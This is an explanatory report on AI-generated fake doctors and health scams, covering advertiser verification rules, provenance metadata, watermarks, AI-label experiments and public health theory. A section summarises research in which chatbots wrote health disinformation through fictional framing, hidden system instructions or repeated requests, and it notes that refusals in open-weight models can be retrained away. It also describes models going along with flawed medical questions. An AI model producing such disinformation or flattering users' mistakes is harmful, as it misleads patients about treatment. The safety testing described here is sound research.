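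Displacement also makes it harder to measure how well a rule works. Suppose Taiwan and a neighbouring country each have 100 scam advertisements a week. Taiwan's rule blocks 60, and 30 of those move to the neighbour, leaving Taiwan with 40 and the neighbour with 130. A researcher using the neighbour as a comparison group would estimate that the rule had cut Taiwan's advertisements by 90, although the total across both countries had fallen by only 30. The Reuters documents don't say how many of Taiwan's blocked advertisements reappeared, only that Meta recouped much of the lost revenue.

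Sellers can also reach buyers without advertisements. Police figures released in August 2026 show that fraud cases in Taiwan involving online posts and one-page shopping sites had risen by 56% and losses by 733%, a more than fivefold rise in the average loss per case. Fraudsters have used cheap farm produce and fan merchandise as bait, and a fake doctor's supplement shop could work the same way. According to mashdigi, Meta has also warned that scammers are moving to private messages.

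If every country verified advertisers, dishonest sellers would have nowhere else to move their advertisements, though they could still use unpaid posts. Meta's staff wrote that verification had to be "enforced globally" to do more than relocate scams. A rule in one country can still protect people there, but some of the scams it blocks move to people in other countries.

### Singapore, the European Union and South Korea

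Singapore already restricted advertisers when Horwitz ran his test, and on 18 August 2026 its police announced a stricter code for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. By 31 January 2027, the platforms must check advertisers' identities against government-issued records (Chee, 2026, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code*). They must also block advertisements for financial services from firms without a Singapore licence. Breaking the code is a crime punishable by fines of up to S$1 million.

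The licence rule doesn't cover health. A supplement seller will have to prove who they are, but not that they are qualified to recommend a treatment. Singapore could extend the rule to clinics and pharmacies fairly easily, since they usually need licences, but that would still leave out many supplements.

The deadline for the new code hasn't passed, so it can't have produced measurable results yet. Two earlier codes, for communication and e-commerce services, came into effect in June 2024. Police say scam cases on online services were 37% lower in 2025 than in 2024 and credit safeguards of this kind, but the figure has no comparison group. Scammers may also have moved to services that the codes don't cover.

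The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced preliminary findings on 3 December that people in the EU had seen millions of deceptive advertisements billions of times, and that Meta had not properly assessed the risk or taken effective measures against it. Some of the advertisements used AI-made versions of public figures who seemed to have profited from an investment. The Commission suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. The case concerns financial scams, but verifying every advertiser would also cover people selling health products.

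Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in the past year, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 figures. The maximum fine is larger than the 4.8% of revenue that Meta's staff thought it could lose by verifying all advertisers. However, Meta might not be fined, or might be fined much less than the maximum, whereas it would lose the revenue every year.

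Other rules deal with the use of AI itself. South Korea's government announced in December 2025 that it would require labels on AI-made advertisements, after fabricated experts began endorsing food and medicines online. Taiwan already requires platforms to disclose when an advertisement uses a deepfake or an AI-generated image of a person. 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成* reports that in August 2026 Taiwan fined Meta NT$5 million for breaking that rule and another NT$5 million over its handling of suspected scam advertisements. Meta said it had dealt with more than 99% of reported links within 24 hours.

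Opposition politicians in Taiwan think the penalties are too light. In 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*, they put the average fine at NT$31,000 per case and called for clear standards for setting fines, up to the legal maximum of NT$100 million. Companies can treat a small fine as a cost of business, but the threat of $180,000 per advertisement persuaded Meta to change its system.

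### When someone steals a doctor's face

Doctors often have to find and report fakes of themselves, and the platform may not agree that the fakes break its rules. Professor Taylor-Robinson needed six weeks and Full Fact's help to get unpaid TikTok videos removed. According to Pelley's report, Canadian doctors whose faces appear in paid advertisements have no clear way to get the ads removed.

Reporting a fake doesn't always work, even when many people do it. Reuters reported that a hacker took over a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter's Facebook account in October 2024 and used her name and face to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The account stayed online for at least a month, and she estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before taking it down. By then a former army officer had lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues had lost money. This was a hacked account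 rather than an advertisement, but a doctor trying to remove a fake endorsement might face the same delay.

Platforms' rules can also be too narrow. When Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke its written policies. The other 77% broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". An advertisement in which an invented doctor implies that a powder can replace insulin could similarly comply with the written rules.

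Taiwan's 24-hour deadline gives victims a better chance, but they may still need to warn the public themselves. In July 2026 Tan Dunci, a Taiwanese health personality, told her Facebook followers that AI-made videos were using her face and voice to sell drain cleaner and food. *譚敦慈遭AI冒名假代言！親揭「病史」打臉詐騙* (李, 2026) reports that she exposed one of the fakes by pointing to her medical history. Seaweed is the main food she has to avoid because of a past thyroid condition. One follower admitted almost buying a chopping board. It isn't clear whether the videos were paid advertisements, which the law covers, or ordinary posts.

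### The cost to honest health advertisers

An identity check would add little to an honest clinic's costs. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. Stone said Meta rejected the company because its process took too long. Delay could matter more than the fee to a health agency that needs to warn people about an outbreak that day. A small charity might also struggle to produce the right documents, especially if it advertises in several countries with different rules.

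Stricter fraud detection would block more honest advertisers. If Meta's software estimates the odds accurately, no more than about one in 20 of the advertisers banned at the current 95% threshold should be honest, compared with up to one in five at an 80% threshold. But the current rule lets a seller rated 90% likely to be a fraud keep buying advertisements at a higher price. Meta could reduce both kinds of mistake by asking such sellers for proof of identity, or for evidence that the product works, before showing their advertisements.

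Checking health claims would be the most expensive option, because someone with medical knowledge has to judge each one. AI makes this harder by producing more versions of an advertisement. Meta's tools suggested ten variants of Horwitz's advertisements, with new pictures and text, and offered to test them all on users. One variant included the phrase "a steady weekly income". If similar tools rewrote an honest clinic's cautious message about blood pressure, the clinic could end up paying to promote a claim it never made. A platform that offers such tools would need to check the variants as well as the original.

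### Sellers who don't need to advertise

Advertising rules do not apply to unpaid accounts selling supplements, so promotion can continue without advertising. Members of the 20 largest anti-vaccine groups studied by Chiou and Tucker published more than 24,000 posts between May and October 2017, after Facebook's ban. Ten people wrote about a third of the posts, and many posts linked to false stories. Members did not have to buy an advertisement or prove their identity to post.

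The rules also only partly cover affiliates, who earn commission from a shop. An affiliate who buys advertisements can pass an identity check under their own name, while the shop denies any connection with the claims, as Wellness Nest did. The shop or marketplace could cancel commissions and also verify affiliates before paying them, whether they bought an advertisement or posted the video for free.

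## Do labels, proof of origin and limits on AI tools work?

A mark inside a video file can stay with the video when it is shared, and a platform that reads the mark can label the video as AI-made, whether or not anyone paid to promote it. AI companies can also stop their tools from writing false health claims.

### How a file carries its origin

When an AI tool makes a video of an invented doctor for a seller, the simplest way to record the video's origin is in metadata, which is text inside the file that viewers don't normally see. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, defines a metadata field for marking a picture as made by AI, and Meta AI uses it. But anyone with basic software can edit or delete ordinary metadata.

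The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard that makes the record of a file's origin hard to forge.

1. The AI tool writes a record that names the tool and can also give the author and the editing history.
2. It calculates a short code from the contents of the file and adds the code to the record. Any change to the picture would produce a different code.
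3. It signs the record with a secret digital key that belongs to the company.
4. A platform that receives the file checks the signature, recalculates the code and compares it with the one in the record.
5. If everything matches, the platform can rely on the record and show a label.

The signature reveals changes to the record but can't stop someone from deleting it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that a screenshot doesn't keep the record, and that platforms that don't support the standard may remove it.

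A watermark is part of the picture or sound. Google's SynthID, for example, makes tiny changes to an image that people can't see but Google's detector can find. These changes can survive a screenshot, because the screenshot copies the picture, but heavy editing can damage them. A detector for one company's watermark generally can't read another's. Meta and TikTok introduced AI content detectors in 2026, according to EBU Spotlight (2026). When Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies that August, it found only six and fooled all but one.

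| Signal | Where it is | How people lose or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary metadata | A text field in the file | Editing the field; taking a screenshot; uploading to a platform that strips it |
| Signed metadata (C2PA) | A signed record attached to the file | Taking a screenshot; uploading to a platform that strips it |
| Invisible watermark (SynthID) | In the picture or sound | Heavy editing |
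| Visible watermark | On the picture | Cropping or covering it |

In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested how well these signals survive (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools, posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could detect. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its AI label to the downloaded files. Someone who downloads a labelled video from one of the other platforms and posts it elsewhere may therefore remove the label unintentionally.

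### A label for AI is not a label for falsehood

Metadata and watermarks show how someone made a file, not whether its claims are correct. Some health videos made with AI are accurate and others are wrong, and the same is true of videos made without it.

| | AI-made | Human-made |
|---|---|---|
| True | A hospital's avatar explains how to use an inhaler | A nurse explains the same thing on her phone |
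| False | "Dr Alejandro Gómez" says that four fruits starve cancer cells | A real presenter says that vaccines cause autism |

Even a perfect labelling system would only tell patients whether a video was AI-generated, when they need to know whether its health claims are true. A signed record of origin could even make a real presenter's false claims more credible, because it would correctly show that a camera had filmed the presenter. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on some videos when C2PA metadata supports it.

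Meta now relies more on labels and less on removal. Čejková (2026), in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, compared successive versions of the company's rules. In July 2024 Meta moved manipulated media from its list of misinformation it removes to its list of content it labels. It still removes misinformation that could cause physical harm, and promotions of miracle cures.

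Čejková describes a Czech case from early 2026 in which the difference between labelling and removal mattered. An AI-made news report on Facebook used a real television presenter's face to announce that someone had pushed a prominent cardiologist under a metro train. An AI-generated version of the cardiologist then accused doctors of keeping patients ill and recommended a supposed cure that cleans the blood vessels. A fact-checking group that works with Meta flagged the video, and Meta took it down, probably under the rule on miracle cures. A label would have left it online with a note that AI was involved. Removal didn't stop the profile that posted the video, which is active again.

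### How often platforms apply the labels

Platforms still miss many AI-made files, even when the files carry standard signals. In October 2025 Indicator reported that five platforms had labelled only 169 of its 516 test posts containing AI-made images and videos. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues used a wider range of tools in September.

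| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Share labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | – | 41% (7 of 17) |

The rates seem to be improving, but the two audits used different tools, and the September figures are based on a few uploads from one account per platform. Labelling varied widely by AI tool. All four platforms labelled everything from Gemini, while X, YouTube and Instagram labelled nothing from the Chinese video tool Kling. YouTube did not label an OpenAI video with machine-readable signals, but it did label a video from another company, Luma, that had only a visible watermark. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, which may explain why it labelled the Luma video.

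Sometimes the platforms don't look for the right signal. In Indicator's March test, Instagram recognised some Meta AI images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC explains that those three weren't checking the metadata field that Meta uses.

Uploads by researchers are easier to label than real posts, because researchers leave the signals in place. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also examined 500 posts they found by searching the four platforms. They used the EU's legal definition of a deepfake, which covers realistic AI content that people could mistake for something genuine, including a person who doesn't exist but plausibly could. Deepfake doctors and invented experts could both meet this definition.

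The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts from searches on subjects such as war, floods and politics, and only 14 of them (33%) had a platform label. Labels were more common on posts from searches such as "madewithai", whose makers had less reason to hide their use of AI. The researchers coded a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes, which platforms may also miss more often. They did not search for health content, so the labelling rate for fake doctors could be higher or lower.

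Viewers can also miss a label that a platform has applied. In a larger sample of 10,722 posts, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. TikTok and X showed all their labels on the post.

If platforms label only a third of AI-made videos, viewers can infer little from a missing label. Hallam's 50 TikTok results for "health tips" included 42 apparently AI-made videos. If TikTok labelled 14 of those, the other 28 would still make up more than three-quarters of the 36 unlabelled videos.

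### What labels do to belief and sharing

A label can only work if people notice it, and many don't. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short text by ChatGPT about diets, supplements or snacks. Half of the texts ended with a note that ChatGPT had written them. Only 41.5% of the people who received the note recalled seeing any source, and only 35% correctly named AI. People with more education and better knowledge of nutrition were more likely to name AI, so labels may be least useful to those who most need help judging nutrition advice.

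The note made no significant difference to how much people trusted the text or whether they intended to follow it. Trust averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it. People who noticed the note were less willing to share the text than those who overlooked it, but the two groups also differed in education and knowledge, so the note may not be the reason. Only 17 of the 569 participants who drafted a WhatsApp message about what they had read mentioned AI. All the texts were accurate, so the experiment didn't test whether a label protects people from bad advice.

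Other health experiments suggest that labels can make people doubt good information. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study in which people trusted AI-written health information more than human-written information, but rated content as less reliable when a label attributed it to AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated AI-written messages on disease prevention slightly lower when they knew AI had written them. A hospital that labels an accurate video could therefore lose some of its audience's trust, while a seller who removes the label would not.

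The clearest test of such side effects wasn't specific to health. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 social media posts, each with a claim and an image. The posts covered every combination of true or false claims and AI-made or human-made images, and a quarter of them paired a true claim with an AI-made image. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI-made images, and a third group saw some labels on the wrong images.

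People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI-made images when the images were labelled, compared with 82.1% when they were not. But the labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI-made images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. People seemed to treat a label as a sign that a claim was false and its absence as a sign that it was true. Overall, their ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from a d' of 0.47 to 0.41. Wrong labels misled them in the same way. Even so, about 76% said they would like to see such labels on real platforms.

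The extra belief in unlabelled falsehoods could matter a great deal in health. A viewer who has learned to look for AI labels might believe a real person promoting an alkaline diet for cancer because there is no label. However, the experiment used still images, and an earlier study of headlines found no such effect.

The wording of a label also matters. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested several labels on misleading AI-made images with 7,579 Americans in 2023. In their first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.14 SD, and a "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 SD. The plain label had no significant effect on willingness to share, while labels that called the image manipulated or false reduced it. In the second experiment, a label saying that AI had made the image and that it could mislead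 people lowered belief by 0.34 SD. But a platform can add the warning that an image could mislead only after someone has judged the content, which again raises the dispute over who decides what is false.

A label can also change what people think of a message without changing how much the message persuades them. For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as whether to allow drug imports. On average, the arguments moved people's opinions by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Telling readers that an expert AI model had written the arguments made almost no difference (0.11 points, with a margin of error of about ±1.9), although nearly all of them believed the label. Calling the AI an expert may have offset some distrust. The researchers had also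 corrected factual errors in the arguments, and a label might work better against a weak argument.

Experiments on general text and video have had broadly similar results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that British adults rated an article as less accurate if it had an AI label, but the label had limited other effects. In *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, labels made videos seem less authentic but did not directly change people's trust in them or willingness to share them. Clark and Lewandowsky found that the fake confession influenced viewers even when they knew it was fake, which suggests that an AI label alone would be a weak defence against a persuasive fake doctor.

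### Which labelling duties are in force

The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A July amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, but *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, explains that the substance of Article 50's transparency duties did not change. The amendment did give companies more time to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market, an extension that ended on 2 December, according to Compliance Hub.

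| Place | Who must act | What they must do | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Companies that provide AI tools | Put machine-readable marks on the output | August 2026, or December 2026 for older systems |
| EU | People and organisations that use AI professionally | Visibly disclose deepfakes | August 2026 |
| China | Platforms | Review and label AI content | September 2025 |
| California | AI companies | Disclose AI-made images, video and audio clearly | Summer 2026 |

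In March 2026, Indicator listed India, South Korea and Vietnam among the countries that had adopted labelling rules or were about to do so. South Korea's plans include labels for advertisements.

The EU rule is narrower than the requirement to label all AI content that EBU Spotlight describes. It requires visible disclosure of AI-made images, audio and video only for deepfakes, and it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who earns commission from a fake doctor probably couldn't claim that exemption. However, videos from before August don't need labels, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, so the rule does not cover many of the invented experts that Maldita.es counted.

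Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They are a serious threat to a company that makes AI tools, but much less of one to an anonymous seller who is already breaking consumer law. The Act also doesn't directly require platforms to find and label content that sellers leave unmarked. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks, including risks to public health, and lists prominent deepfake labels as one optional way to do so. China's rules directly require platforms to find and label unmarked content, which could work better if platforms detect enough of it.

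### Proving who the doctor is

A rule that requires makers to mark their fakes depends on the people with the most reason to remove the mark. Genuine doctors, however, benefit from passing an identity check. A platform could ask anyone who presents themselves as a doctor for a licence number, check it against the official medical register, confirm that the account belongs to the person on the register, and then show a badge. C2PA records can also name an author, so a hospital could sign its own videos. The signature would show only that someone with a particular key had signed the file, so the platform would still have to confirm that the key belonged to the hospital.

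Such a check would catch both main kinds of fake doctor. Professor Taylor-Robinson's impersonator would fail because the account was not his, and "Dr Alejandro Gómez" would fail because no register lists him. The check would not depend on detecting AI, so better video tools would not weaken it much. Forged documents would still be a risk, as they are for advertisers, but a false licence is easier to catch than a false address because it can be checked against an official register.

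A badge would have to certify something specific, because viewers could reasonably mistake the Meta Verified badges on AI-generated healers for proof of medical training. A badge could also persuade people more than it should. König and colleagues cite a vaccination study in which messages with an expert label were rated better than messages with an AI label or no source. A badge would therefore make a doctor's account more valuable to steal, and add authority to a real doctor who sells a useless treatment, such as the one who endorsed the Taiwanese probiotic.

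Platforms would also need a policy for people who aren't registered doctors. Nurses, dietitians and researchers may not appear on a doctors' register, and a patient who describes her own illness doesn't need a licence. The simplest rule would apply only to accounts that use a medical title or show someone in the role of a doctor. Sellers could respond by switching to fake characters who aren't presented as doctors, such as monks and grandmothers.

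### Do chatbots refuse to write false health claims?

AI companies can reduce the supply of false claims if their tools refuse to write them. In 2023 Menz and colleagues asked several chatbots for health disinformation, such as claims that sunscreen causes cancer. Most of the chatbots often complied, but Anthropic's Claude refused every request, according to their 2024 study in the BMJ. Modi and colleagues repeated the test in November 2025. A third of their 90 requests to each chatbot were direct, and the rest used a character or a fictional setting. They counted an answer as disinformation if it presented a false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

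| Chatbot | Disinformation on direct requests, 2023 | Disinformation on direct requests, 2025 | Disinformation on indirect requests, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| ChatGPT | Some | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Gemini (Bard in 2023) | Some | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Copilot | None | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Llama (through HuggingChat in 2023 and Meta AI in 2025) | Some | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |
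| Grok | – | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |

The results for Claude and ChatGPT show that a widely used chatbot can refuse such requests consistently, but Copilot's show that safeguards can get worse when a company changes its model. Gemini's refusals seemed to depend on a request's wording rather than its content, so testing only direct requests would have made it look as safe as Claude. The table covers only English text from late 2025, and companies have since replaced several of the models, so it doesn't show which chatbot is safest today.

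In a 2025 study in the Annals of Internal Medicine, Modi and other researchers tested a different weakness, the system instructions a business uses to set up its own chatbot on a company's model. The chatbot's users normally don't see these instructions, and someone could use them to make a general model give patients false health answers. A test in which the public version of ChatGPT or Claude refuses every request therefore doesn't show what the same company's model would do under hidden instructions.

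Repeated requests also affect the results. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, researchers asked models for medical disinformation with supporting references over four consecutive rounds. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced nearly everything requested. The most resistant model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o accessed through Copilot, refused in only 15 of 50 cases. A test with one attempt per request, like the one by Modi and colleagues, may therefore overstate how well a safeguard works against someone who keeps trying.

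Even if chatbots refused every request for health misinformation, the effect on fake-doctor videos would be limited. A seller who already has a script about miracle fruits only needs a tool to turn it into a video. None of these three tests covered video or voice tools, where refusing to copy a real doctor's face without consent could do more good.

### Wrong answers to honest questions

Refusing malicious requests doesn't help a patient who asks an honest question and gets a wrong answer. A filter for false statements wouldn't catch omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark.

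One cause is that chatbots tend to go along with the user. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) tested models with illogical requests for medical information, and the models often complied even when they had the information needed to spot the error. The paper warns that simple mistakes in a question could lead to false answers in the same way. If a patient asks for the best diet to replace insulin, a list of foods would be more dangerous than a refusal because it would confirm the patient's mistake.

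False claims can also get past safeguards when they are written in medical language. Malkoç describes a Lancet Digital Health study by Omar and colleagues (2026), who ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models, using real hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 clinician-approved scenarios. Safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from invented ones when the false claims were in familiar clinical language. This is a particular problem for AI summaries at the top of search results, which may draw on a confident page that uses the right vocabulary and may reach people who never chose to consult an AI system.

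Developers have responded with filters on questions and answers and with short warnings that chatbots can make mistakes. Modi and colleagues note that few outsiders have checked how well the filters work. They also worry that advertising, which OpenAI has begun to test in ChatGPT, could change companies' incentives to keep strict controls. A company that earns money from supplement advertisements beside its chatbot's answers would face a conflict of interest like the one Meta has with scam advertisements. If outsiders regularly put the same questions to each new model, they could see whether answers were improving or getting worse.

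### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish the weights of their models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, as DeepSeek has done and Meta has done with Llama. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy, and the company can't see what users ask it, add a filter or withdraw it later. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users can retrain their copies to remove the refusals. They can also switch off any watermark that separate software adds after the model produces an image.

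Strict safeguards at one company may therefore change where a seller gets the material without changing how much of it exists. This was already true of hosted chatbots in November 2025, since Gemini alone produced disinformation on all six topics that Modi and colleagues tested. Safeguards still deter some people, perhaps including casual sellers, because running their own model takes more skill and money than opening an app. They also protect the much larger number of people who ask popular chatbots honest health questions and will never download a model.

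## What does public health theory say about choosing between them?

A chatbot that refuses to invent a cancer cure protects people even if they never know about the request, whereas a media literacy course protects only those who attend, remember the lessons and apply them. Public health researchers have compared these two kinds of measures for decades, mostly for diet, smoking and infectious disease. Few of them were considering AI, so their conclusions apply to AI-generated health misinformation only by analogy.

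### Lowering everyone's risk or protecting a few

Geoffrey Rose set out the basic choice in his 1985 paper "Sick individuals and sick populations". According to *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026), he separated the question of why a particular person falls ill from the question of why one population has more illness than another, which researchers often confuse. A woman may believe the fake Professor Taylor-Robinson because her symptoms frighten her and she can't get an appointment. Her country may have more such believers than a neighbouring country because platforms check fewer advertisers in hers. A study comparing viewers within her country would miss that cause, since they all use the same platforms.

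Rose's high-risk strategy is to find and protect the most susceptible people, while his population strategy is to lower the risk for everyone. *Combating Disease Mongering* (2006) summarises his case for the population strategy. Risk factors almost always follow a bell curve, and the many people at low risk may produce more cases than the few at high risk.

Suppose that 10,000 people in a town of 100,000 have a 5% risk of a disease and the other 90,000 have a 1% risk. The high-risk group would have 500 cases and everyone else would have 900. Halving the risk in the high-risk group would prevent 250 cases, but cutting everyone's risk by a quarter would prevent 350. If the high-risk group's risk were 20%, halving it would prevent 1,000 cases, compared with 725 from cutting everyone's risk by a quarter. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* (2020), which compares the two strategies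 for smoking, similarly concludes that the better one depends on the disease, how its risk factors are distributed and how far a measure can reduce them.

Rose also described what became known as the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. If a lesson for 200,000 people prevented 250 harmful decisions, at least 799 of every 800 people would have gained nothing from it. This can weaken public support for such measures. The paradox is a bigger problem for literacy teaching than for advertising rules, because viewers give up no time when a platform checks its advertisers.

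Rose warned that everyone bears the side effects of a population measure, although few people benefit. A public campaign about AI-generated content, for example, could make a whole country doubt real nurses as well as fake doctors, even though most people would never have followed a fake doctor's advice.

His distinction doesn't match the one between demand-side measures and supply-side controls. Adams, Mytton and colleagues (2016), in *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable*, combine it with how much "agency" a measure demands of people, meaning the time, money, knowledge and willpower they need to benefit. Applied to false health claims, their framework gives four combinations.

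| | People must do a lot | People need to do little |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | School literacy courses; prebunking advertisements | Downranking; advertiser verification; chatbots that refuse harmful requests |
| People most at risk | A lesson for patients who have just had a diagnosis | Advertising software that stops showing cures to people who have clicked on one |

The last combination is easy to overlook. Meta's advertising software tends to do the opposite by showing more scams to people who click on them.

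### Effort and intrusion

*A Framework for Public Health Action* (Frieden, 2010) arranges public health measures in a five-tier pyramid. Measures near the base reach more people and require less effort from each of them. The paper does not discuss misinformation, so the last column below is only one way of applying its tiers.

| Tier | Frieden's examples | Possible equivalent for false health claims |
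|---|---|---|
| Counselling and education (top) | Advice on diet and exercise | Literacy lessons, tips and warnings |
| Clinical care | Treatment for high blood pressure | A doctor who corrects a patient's belief during an appointment |
| Long-lasting protection | Vaccination; colonoscopy | A prebunk, if its effect lasted |
| Changing the context | Fluoridated water; smoke-free laws; less salt in packaged food | Ranking, advertising rules and safer chatbots |
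| Socioeconomic factors (base) | Less poverty; better education | Affordable care, so that fewer people rely on strangers online |

In Frieden's account, changing the context makes the healthy option the default, so people have to make an effort *not* to benefit. Downranking meets this standard because a viewer would have to search for the fake doctor. An AI label doesn't, because it requires almost as much effort from the viewer as a printed tip does.

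Frieden considers education generally the least effective type of measure. Strong, personal advice from a doctor doubles the quit rate among smokers who are willing to quit, but 90% of them still fail. School antismoking programmes are popular despite consistent evidence of little or no benefit. Frieden thinks this is because education needs little political support, whereas taxes and marketing bans are harder to pass. The Informed Health Choices lessons showed a much larger benefit on tests, but a year later most of the students still relied on personal experience when deciding whether to follow a health claim.

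He advises acting at every tier, including education. Education is often the only measure available, and it can work better alongside a change of context. Teaching people about condoms, for example, is more effective where condoms are easy to get.

The pyramid ranks measures by their likely impact, but a powerful measure may also interfere more with people's lives. In 2007 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, proposed an "intervention ladder" that ranks measures by how much they restrict choice. More restrictive measures need a stronger justification.

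| Rung, from least to most intrusive | Example for false health claims |
|---|---|
| Do nothing, or only monitor | Counting the accounts of fake doctors |
| Provide information | Tips and labels |
| Enable choice | A setting that hides AI-generated health videos |
| Change the default | The same setting, switched on unless the user turns it off |
| Offer incentives | Higher payments for videos by verified clinicians |
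| Use disincentives | Higher advertising prices for suspected frauds |
| Restrict choice | Health advertisements only from licensed sellers |
| Eliminate choice | Removal of the account |

The ladder is easiest to apply when a measure restricts the same person it protects, such as a smoker. Deleting a fake doctor's account restricts the seller to protect viewers. It stops the seller from impersonating a professor, and viewers lose only a false endorsement. Deleting a group where patients discuss a disputed treatment also takes something from its members, so it would need a stronger justification.

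Teaching is low on the ladder because people can decline it. *Countering Misinformation* argues that skill-building measures are unlikely to pose major risks to democracy, since anyone can ignore them. This freedom also limits how many people the measures help.

### Changing people or changing the system

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent years designing measures for individuals, and now think their field was wrong to emphasise them. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) distinguishes measures that help fallible people cope with the existing rules (the i-frame) from measures that change the rules (the s-frame). In retirement saving, for example, an i-frame measure enrols workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, and an s-frame measure requires employers to pay into one.

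Chater and Loewenstein argue that i-frame measures, which try to change individual behaviour rather than the system, usually have small effects. They cite an analysis of 126 randomised trials by two American government "nudge units", covering 23 million people. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for nudges in academic journals. Selective publication explained about 70% of the difference. Most evidence on prebunking and literacy also comes from academic journals, so those effects could shrink too when governments adopt the measures.

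Their more serious complaint is that i-frame measures can weaken support for s-frame ones. In one set of experiments, people who learned of a possible nudge towards green energy became less willing to support a carbon tax. Households in Japan randomly assigned to report their energy-saving actions also became less supportive of such a tax. By the same reasoning, voters whose government paid for lessons on deepfakes might see less need for advertising rules.

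Past responses to misinformation do lean towards individuals. John, Gorman and Scales (2025), in *Understanding Interventions to Address Infodemics Through Epidemiological, Socioecological, and Environmental Health Models*, classified 379 measures, mostly from the COVID-19 pandemic. About 40% acted on individuals and 10% were public policies. Some 41% aimed to increase reliable information, but only 12% aimed to reduce unreliable information. The count gives a leaflet the same weight as a change to a platform's software, so it measures where people put their ideas rather than how much each idea achieved. English obesity policy has a similar pattern. Of 312 policies that could affect how much people had to do for themselves, 43% relied heavily on individual effort and 19% were structural, according to *Is Obesity Policy in England Fit for Purpose?*

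Malkoç applies the s-frame argument directly to AI-generated health misinformation in a 2026 viewpoint article. He describes four layers of harm:

- false claims in convincing medical language
- stolen faces and voices of clinicians
- networks of fake sources that seem to agree
- a gradual loss of trust in medicine

He argues that prebunking helps people judge one item at a time, so someone who doubts a single video may still be persuaded by dozens of sources that seem independent. He therefore calls for checks on the source of health information, legal protection for clinicians' identities, and cooperation between platforms to find coordinated campaigns. More unusually, he proposes replacing a deepfake with a disclaimer authorised by the real clinician and keeping the existing links, so that people who follow them see the correction.

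Malkoç acknowledges that his theoretical framework is untested. He proposes experiments, including one on whether going from two channels to four raises trust in a false claim more than going from one to two. Even if the experiments supported his diagnosis, the policy conclusion wouldn't follow from it alone, because individual measures can still help with a systemic problem, as seat belts do on dangerous roads. Malkoç considers media literacy necessary but not a substitute for structural measures.

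Critics of the s-frame argument reply that many supporters of nudges, including the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, have long presented them as an addition to regulation, so governments may not have to choose between the frames. The evidence that one displaces the other is also mixed. Chater and Loewenstein cite a meta-analysis in which environmentally friendly behaviour had a small negative effect on support for policies, and a study of recycling with inconsistent results. In the green energy experiments, support for the tax rose when people learned how little the nudge would achieve. That suggests governments could keep teaching media literacy if they were honest about its limits.

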